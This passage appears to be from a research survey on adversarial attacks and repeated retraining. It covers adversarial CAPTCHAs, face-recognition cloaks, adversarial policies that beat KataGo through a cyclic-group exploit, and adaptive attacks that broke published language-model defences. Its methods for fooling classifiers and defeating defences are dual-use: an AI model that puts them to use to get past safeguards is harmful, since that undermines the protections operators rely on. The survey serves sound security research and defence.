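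Long strings also help the designer, because the solver's success rates on single characters multiply. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) relied on this for their strongest claim in *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*. Their program draws each character by mixing in pixels from a second, misleading one, places it on a background picture, and then adds an adversarial perturbation. To make the perturbation depend less on any one network, the program smooths the gradient to approximate an average over small shifts and changes of scale, which is close to expectation over transformation. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk solved 91.25 per cent of 400 four-character examples, taking 8.5 seconds on average. Many of their errors came from reading a lowercase L as an I, and a designer could leave out the lowercase L.

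Deep networks trained on clean characters read 83 to 99 per cent of them, but the networks listed in the paper read 0 to 7 per cent of the adversarial versions. Shao and colleagues conclude that solvers succeed less than once in a million attempts, but they did not measure this on strings. Their rates for four and six characters equal the single-character rates raised to the fourth and sixth powers. By this calculation, the best solver would still read 24 in a million four-character strings, and the rate falls below one in a million for every network only at six characters. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. The single-character rates are nearly all multiples of 1/271, which suggests a test set of about 271 characters. The low accuracy on single characters is still good evidence that the images misled networks that had not trained on them.

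### A deployment with nearly a billion users

Shi, Ji and colleagues tested adversarial text CAPTCHAs on real solvers in *Text Captcha Is Dead?* (2020). They deployed their system, advCAPTCHA, on an online platform with nearly a billion users. The platform already estimated how likely each visitor was to be a program, and it showed the adversarial images only to visitors it flagged as suspicious. The designers could therefore perturb the text without making the site harder to use for most people.

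Each adversarial image shown to a suspicious visitor also served as a query to the black-box solver, and the typed answer was the solver's output. The designers used these answers to adjust their own substitute network, then made new perturbations against that network. If the owner retrained the solver, the designers could use its new answers to adjust the substitute again, without ever obtaining the solver's weights.

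The adversarial images substantially reduced the solvers' success rate in the online study, but Shao and colleagues object that the recognition rate remained above 30 per cent. At a 30 per cent success rate, a solver needs 3.3 attempts on average for each success. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, considered a CAPTCHA broken at a success rate of 1 per cent.

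The deployment may still have been worthwhile, because extra attempts slow the solver and give the platform more evidence that the visitor is a program. But its benefit depends on the risk estimate, because a solver that avoids suspicion receives ordinary CAPTCHAs and a person wrongly flagged receives the adversarial ones.

### When the solver trains on the altered images

Once a website uses adversarial CAPTCHAs, anyone can collect them, and a solver's owner can pay people to label them or make imitations. Shi and colleagues tested several responses, using CAPTCHAs made against one network and solvers that were built on another and also binarised the images.

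| Solver's response | Ordinary CAPTCHAs solved | Adversarial CAPTCHAs solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 0% |
| Distillation | 94.4% | 5.0–6.8% |
| Thermometer encoding | 92.4% | 7.7–12.2% |
| Training on adversarial images made against other networks | 97.0% | 21.3–28.4% |
| The same, including images made against the designer's network | 97.1% | 39.4–48.6% |

Distillation trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, which mainly makes gradients less useful to an attacker. It helped least, presumably because the designer never used this solver's gradients. Training on adversarial images helped most, even when none of those images came from the designer's network.

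Shi and colleagues describe their CAPTCHAs as resilient because a real solver would not know which network and method the designer had used. Not knowing this may limit the solver to a success rate of 21 to 28 per cent instead of 39 to 49 per cent, but either range is high enough to defeat a website that allows repeated attempts. In the test, the solver also had only one round of retraining, with LeNet, a small network from the 1990s.

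Shao and colleagues considered a solver whose owner collects and labels 1,000 of their adversarial characters. Most of the networks they list learned these examples almost perfectly but read only 2 to 11 per cent of new characters on average, where guessing would give about 2 per cent. The researchers changed the backgrounds between training and testing, and reported no result for new characters on the old backgrounds. The experiment therefore measures how well the solver copes with an unseen distortion, and does not show that retraining fails. Geirhos and colleagues' networks also scored poorly on unfamiliar noise.

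The training set was also small, with about 18 examples of each of the 55 characters, compared with roughly 2,900 in the 2005 study of single characters. Changing the backgrounds is an easy and reasonable response for a designer, but the solver's owner can collect images with the new backgrounds too. A solver trained on many backgrounds might also learn to ignore them. The experiment does not show how many times the designer could change the backgrounds before that happened.

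### Adversarial photographs

Photographs suit the designer better than text in one respect, because a solver cannot binarise them without destroying information needed to classify them. In Shi and colleagues' picture CAPTCHA, people saw a photograph of an object and chose the picture of the same kind of object from ten candidates. They were right about 80 per cent of the time, with or without adversarial perturbations. ResNet-50 classified 63.8 per cent of the unperturbed photographs correctly. Its accuracy on perturbed ones ranged from 0 to 26 per cent, depending on the perturbation method and the network targeted, and filtering raised the highest figure only to 33 per cent.

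These percentages don't show how often a program would pass the test, because the networks had to choose among 1,000 categories, whereas a visitor chooses among ten pictures. Random guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time with ten pictures, so a website would have to ask several such questions in a row. Shi and colleagues left out retraining for photographs because it needed too much computation.

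A more recent study by Litman and Hajaj, *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2026), includes retraining. Stronger classifiers need stronger perturbations, which eventually spoil the picture for people, so Litman and Hajaj looked for ways to mislead a classifier with less noise. One way is to choose carefully which wrong label the classifier should give. Their program needed 175 steps and obvious distortion to make a network call a Shetland sheepdog a sea lion, but only 76 steps and about a sixth of the noise strength to make it call the same dog a hognose snake. The program selects labels by what the network confuses, not by what looks similar to a person.

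Their other change concerns the gradient. The fast gradient sign method alters nearly every pixel by the same amount, including those that hardly affect the network's answer. Litman and Hajaj keep the relative sizes of the gradient's values by dividing by the largest:

$$N_P=\frac{\nabla_xL}{\max|\nabla_xL|}$$

This concentrates the noise in the parts of the picture that matter most to the network. The pictures looked cleaner, but a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, then removed the effect more often, with a success rate of 14.1 per cent compared with 4.0 for the sign method. Adding back a little of the evenly spread noise,

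$$N_S=\mathrm{sign}(N_P)-N_P,$$

reduced the filter's success rate to 3.1 per cent. Litman and Hajaj report that their choice of labels stayed effective as they repeatedly retrained the classifiers on adversarial pictures. This is better evidence than a test against a fixed solver, but it covers classifiers of ordinary design, such as ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Large multimodal models may not make the same mistakes.

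### An audio CAPTCHA and its solver's reply

Websites offer audio CAPTCHAs to people who cannot see picture CAPTCHAs. The visitor listens to a recording of spoken words, letters or digits, usually with background noise, and types what was said. Attackers solve these CAPTCHAs automatically with speech recognisers, often commercial ones. In *Attacks as Defenses*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023, Abdullah, Karleka and colleagues asked whether methods for fooling speech recognisers could protect the recordings, and tested those methods against attackers who knew about them.

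They reviewed 20 published methods and selected three for testing. Two of them calculate a perturbation against one recogniser, as PGD does for images. When other recognisers transcribed the perturbed recordings, their transcripts tended to still sound like the original words, such as "too" for "two", which a solver can easily correct. The third, the Kenansville attack, did much better against recognisers it had not been designed for. It splits a recording into frequencies and deletes the quiet ones. People hardly notice, but recognisers fail because they have not trained on recordings with completely empty frequencies, which never occur naturally.

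A solver can easily remedy this weakness by adding faint random noise, which puts some energy back into every frequency and makes the recording more like those the recogniser was trained on. Abdullah and colleagues tested this on about 560 recordings. They allowed distortion up to the level of an older mobile phone call, which they took as the limit of what people could understand. The original method protected more than 90 per cent of the recordings from transcription by Google's recogniser, but only about 50 per cent when the solver added noise. Two of the other three recognisers gave similar results.

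The researchers then designed a new method, Yeehaw Junction, with this solver in mind. If $A_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$, the new recording has

$$A'_k=\begin{cases}0 & A_k<T_d\\ A_k & T_d\le A_k\le T_c\\ T_c & A_k>T_c\end{cases}$$

The lower threshold $T_d$ removes quiet frequencies, as before. The upper threshold $T_c$ flattens the loudest peaks. People identify vowels largely by the positions of these peaks, which flattening does not change. But recognisers also depend on the peaks' shape, which random noise cannot restore. The program adds noise to each candidate recording before testing it, and looks for the mildest clipping at which the recogniser still returns an empty transcript. This is better for the designer than a wrong transcript, because a solver can learn to correct recurring errors.

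Recordings made against Microsoft's recogniser produced empty transcripts from Google's 93 per cent of the time, IBM's 97 per cent and Wit.ai's 81 per cent. Taking the lowest figure and a CAPTCHA of six separate sounds, Abdullah and colleagues calculated the solver's chance as

$$(1-0.81)^6\approx 0.00005$$

or about one in 21,000. This is generous to the solver in counting every non-empty transcript as correct, but it assumes that the six results are independent. The choice of recogniser mattered a great deal. Recordings made against IBM's recogniser silenced Microsoft's only 31 per cent of the time.

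In a test with 201 people, the new recordings were slightly easier to transcribe than Google's audio reCAPTCHAs. Listeners made an average of 1.21 word errors in phrases of three or four words, compared with 1.50 for reCAPTCHA. They averaged 3.09 errors with the older Kenansville method, when it was made strong enough to withstand added noise. Even so, many listeners would have failed the new CAPTCHAs, because one wrong word is enough to fail.

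### Retraining on the redesigned recordings

Adding noise is only one possible reply, so Abdullah and colleagues also trained new recognisers on recordings made with their own method. They distorted 72,800 recordings and used the same kind of distortion for training and testing. The best network identified 51 per cent of single sounds. For six sounds, that gives

$$0.51^6\approx0.018$$

or 1.8 per cent. The paper also sets the threshold for success at 1 per cent, so the retrained solver succeeded by the paper's own standard. Stronger distortion reduced the best accuracy to 41 per cent and the solver's chance to 0.5 per cent, but stronger distortion also makes the recordings harder for people.

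The result probably understates what retraining can do. The type of network the researchers used had reached only 85 per cent accuracy on undistorted recordings, a rate that would solve 38 per cent of six-sound CAPTCHAs. They chose small networks because large recognisers with recurrent layers had been less robust in earlier work, and they did not retrain a large recogniser for comparison. A solver must identify all six sounds correctly, so a moderate improvement on each sound would greatly increase its pass rate. At 70 per cent per sound, it would pass 12 per cent of the time.

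Abdullah and colleagues suggest that the designer could distort each sound by a different amount. The solver's owner would then have to train over the whole range, which would be harder, but a wide range is not necessarily an obstacle. When Carlini and colleagues trained models to remove noise from images, a wide range of noise levels gave better results than a single one.

Abdullah and colleagues also tested their method against WaveGuard, a published set of five transformations meant to remove adversarial perturbations from speech. The most successful transformation produced a transcript for only 17 per cent of single sounds. But WaveGuard was designed for a different type of perturbation, and they acknowledge that their method might not defeat every defence and expect that someone may eventually break it.

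### Photographs that stay online

A CAPTCHA designer can respond to a retrained solver by changing future images, but people who try to protect published photographs from face recognition cannot respond this way. Programs such as Fawkes and LowKey add small perturbations, sometimes called cloaks, to photographs before their owner posts them. If a company trains a face recogniser on these photographs, it should learn misleading features and fail to identify the same person in an ordinary picture.

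In 2021, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that this protection does not last. The person who cloaks a photograph moves first and only once, while the company can keep the photograph and train a new model years later. Some newer recognisers identified people despite the older cloaks, without having been designed to resist them. A company could also obtain the cloaking program, make its own cloaked photographs and train a recogniser on them, just as a CAPTCHA solver can train on adversarial images. The researchers also found that cloaked photographs could be detected.

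If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a new model defeats a particular cloak, the chance that the cloak still works after ten years is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. Better cloaks protect only later photographs, and one successful model is enough to expose all the earlier ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this is not an arms race, because users cannot change the cloaks on photographs they have already released.

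CAPTCHAs avoid most of this danger because each test only has to resist automated solving until the visitor answers. But a solver can still train on old images, and if the designer makes only small changes to the next version, the solver may already have learned most of it.

### Illusions, motion and interaction

Many websites have replaced distorted text with tasks that ask visitors to recognise pictures, move objects or click in the right place. Picture recognition alone now gives little protection. Litman and Hajaj cite work at ETH Zurich in which an object detection program solved all the picture challenges in Google's reCAPTCHA v2, compared with 68 to 71 per cent in earlier studies. The program needed about as many challenges to pass as people did.

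Some designers look for differences between human and machine vision that do not depend on a calculated perturbation. IllusionCAPTCHA, published in 2025, hides one image within another and offers answers chosen to mislead a language model. In its designers' tests, the models failed every time, while about 87 per cent of people passed at the first attempt. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and none had been trained on such illusions.

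In 2012, Xu and colleagues broke NuCaptcha, a commercial CAPTCHA in which the letters move across a video. The movement helped their program, which could follow a letter through many frames and use the clearest views. Packing the letters more tightly made the program's task harder but also made the CAPTCHA too difficult for people. The program failed on another version, in which letters made of scattered dots are hard to see in any single frame but become visible to people when they move. As with overlapping letters in text CAPTCHAs, the program had difficulty separating the characters from their surroundings.

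Interactive puzzles require a program to understand an instruction, plan several actions and carry them out accurately. Open CaptchaWorld, a benchmark from May 2025, contains 225 puzzles of 20 types to be solved in a web browser. People solved 93.3 per cent, while the best system, an agent using OpenAI's o3, solved 40 per cent. Later that year, *COGNITION* found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still had difficulty with exact clicking and counting.

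OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so these scores no longer describe the strongest solvers. The scores also come mostly from models that had not been specifically trained on the puzzles. Fine-tuning made a small model nearly perfect on the distorted words in *MCA-Bench*, so a low score from a model without such training may mean only that nobody has yet collected examples of a new puzzle. To estimate how long the puzzle will last, a designer would have to train a solver on it before deploying it.

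Shi and colleagues note that a program can send a puzzle it cannot solve to a paid human worker and submit the answer, and no perturbation can prevent this without also shutting out legitimate visitors. Google's reCAPTCHA relies less on puzzles by first checking a visitor's earlier activity on Google's services and showing a challenge only when that activity is inconclusive.

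## Repeated attack and retraining in Go programs and language models

Most of the CAPTCHA studies tested a single round of retraining. Researchers have run longer contests with programs that play the board game Go, which provide evidence on whether developers can make a model safe by training it on each new attack. Go programs ought to be easier to protect than image classifiers, because the best ones play far better than any person and an attacker can make only legal moves. Their training already resembles the min-max problem behind adversarial training, since every practice game is against an opponent trying to win.

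### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

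Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so it was not trained to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then the latest version with more and more search.

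The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass while it was behind, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while doing so could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a different weakness.

The new attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet amateurs can beat the attacker, which plays Go poorly but has learned to exploit one type of mistake.

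The mistake concerns cyclic groups, in which the stones form a closed ring. The attacker builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which even an amateur would know to do, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

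Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

### Training on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated networks, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

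In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this contest for another year and tested two more defences: nine rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. In the table, each attacker's computation includes all the earlier training it built on.

| Program attacked | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, as a share of the program's |
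|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Newly retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Newly retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
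| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, and the attacker rescues a group that had seemed lost.

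In February 2024, KataGo's developer added training positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December 2023 version. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent and the gift attacker's from 91 per cent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker further against the new KataGo, and it reached the 75 per cent win rate in the table. This extra training took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo itself.

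### Nine rounds of retraining

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with the June 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, they trained it on games it played, 18 per cent against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker against the updated KataGo.

| Round | Retraining KataGo (GPU-days) | Training the attacker (GPU-days) | Most visits KataGo used in the attacker's training |
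|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

KataGo learned to beat each attacker in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits, and it usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds too. But the ninth attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

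Tseng and colleagues tested the defence against a new attacker, trained only against the final program. They started its training from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to exploit rings. The new attacker also learned a cyclic attack, and it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

Retraining also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The June 2022 version won 66 per cent of games against the final one, although both were far stronger than any person.

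### Why training on old attacks did not stop new ones

A person who knows how to defend one ring can defend them all, because the defence is always to capture the stones inside first. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning this general rule. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version made larger, oblong rings. The ninth-round attacker placed a small diamond of stones inside the ring, while the separately trained attacker left many of its own stones open to capture as it prepared to cut the ring. These differences hardly matter to a person, but each was enough to defeat a program that had trained on other versions of the attack.

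Rings can differ in size, in the space they enclose and in how close the surrounding groups are to capture, so there are far too many combinations to cover one at a time. An attacker needs only one that works and gains little by looking for others after finding it, so each round of retraining gives KataGo many examples of one variation and few of the rest. The image networks that trained on one type of noise and failed on another had a similar problem.

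KataGo also gets little practice with rings in ordinary training, because they seldom arise when it plays itself and both sides have the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of this weakness. They found that the ninth-round attacker also won 36 per cent of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, despite never having trained against it. The two programs still shared a weakness after being retrained in different ways.

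Another possible cause of the weakness was the convolutional network, whose small filters may be poor at following a ring of stones across the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. With 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional, but a retrained attacker won 78 per cent of games against it. The attacker's share of computation in the table is high because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training. The extra training needed to beat it took 409 GPU-days.

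The transformer's errors also depended on whether the stones formed a ring. In one position on an 11 by 11 board, Black was winning, but the program put White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent on average. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from Wang and colleagues' attacker, it lowered the measured probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. But because the games were recorded, the attacker could not adapt to the new network. The result is therefore comparable to KataGo's success against old attackers, not to a test against a retrained attacker.

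KataGo released stronger networks in March and April 2026. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that a new transformer version misreads fewer complicated fights. This is an improvement in ordinary play, but testing whether the ring weakness remains would require training a new attacker against these networks.

Defences for language models have also failed against adaptive attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some of them based on training. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most defences. The original tests had greatly overstated the protection, as had those of the image defences that adaptive attacks broke. Nasr and colleagues did not retrain the models after each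 attack, so their results do not show what repeated retraining would achieve.

### Whether retraining raises the attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that retraining need not stop every attack if it makes attacks require enough computation to deter attackers. The Go experiments give this some support. In the third round, the attacker reached a 75 per cent win rate against KataGo at 256 visits after 273 GPU-days. In the fourth, the researchers gave up after 1,195 GPU-days without reaching that rate, although they think a better training schedule would have saved about 420 GPU-days. The later rounds are hard to compare because the researchers stopped several of them early, when KataGo was still using little search.

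The separately trained attacker passed a 60 per cent win rate against the final program at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. Its progress stalled at higher search levels. Retraining therefore seems to have made KataGo harder to beat when it searches deeply, but not when its search is shallow.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and retraining KataGo took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The retraining figure understates the computation needed for defence, because someone has to find each attack before KataGo can train on it. Tseng and colleagues did both, so producing the final program took 282 GPU-days of retraining and another 4,109 to train the first eight attackers, not counting the original one. The separately trained attacker took 1,401 GPU-days in all. A developer who waits for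 outsiders to find attacks avoids most of the computation, but each attack then works until the developer learns of it and finishes retraining.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program fully. Finding attacks took most of the computation, so they propose looking for ways to produce many different attacks with less computation. None of these experiments used a collection that large.

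### Limiting queries and updating quickly

A deployed system can also limit how often an attacker uses it and can change between attacks. If an attack costs $C$ to develop and earns $g$ per day until the developer fixes the weakness after $T$ days, it pays only if

$$gT>C$$

Query limits raise $C$, and faster updates reduce $T$. Updates clearly work against known attacks, since KataGo's developer almost completely stopped two of them within three months. But the updated training has to cover the attack. The cyclic attacker that beat the December 2023 version also beat earlier networks of the same design, and it kept beating new releases until the developer added its positions to the training.

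The attacker has an advantage if developing a new attack takes less time than updating the model. The extra training that beat the May 2024 version took 293 GPU-days, which would be about three days on 100 GPUs if the work could be divided evenly.

The evidence for query limits is less direct. The attackers trained on huge numbers of games against KataGo, so a strict limit would have made this method impractical. But KataGo is free to download, so an attacker can practise on a private copy. Attacks can also carry over to programs the attacker has never used. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People who had learned the cyclic strategy beat both programs. Tseng and colleagues proposed defences that update while an attacker is still learning, but did not test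 any.

### Useful protection that can still fail

A defence may be worth having even if a determined attacker can break it. After KataGo had been retrained for nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker won 97 per cent against the undefended KataGo. An attacker with a limited budget might well give up, although the ninth-round attacker's results show that a better-funded one could win far more often.

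A 4 per cent failure rate matters more when each failure does more harm and when the attacker can try more often. Over 50 independent games, the attacker would have an 87 per cent chance of winning at least one. A person using KataGo to study Go can ignore such losses, but the same rate would be far too high for a system in which one successful attack could cause lasting harm.
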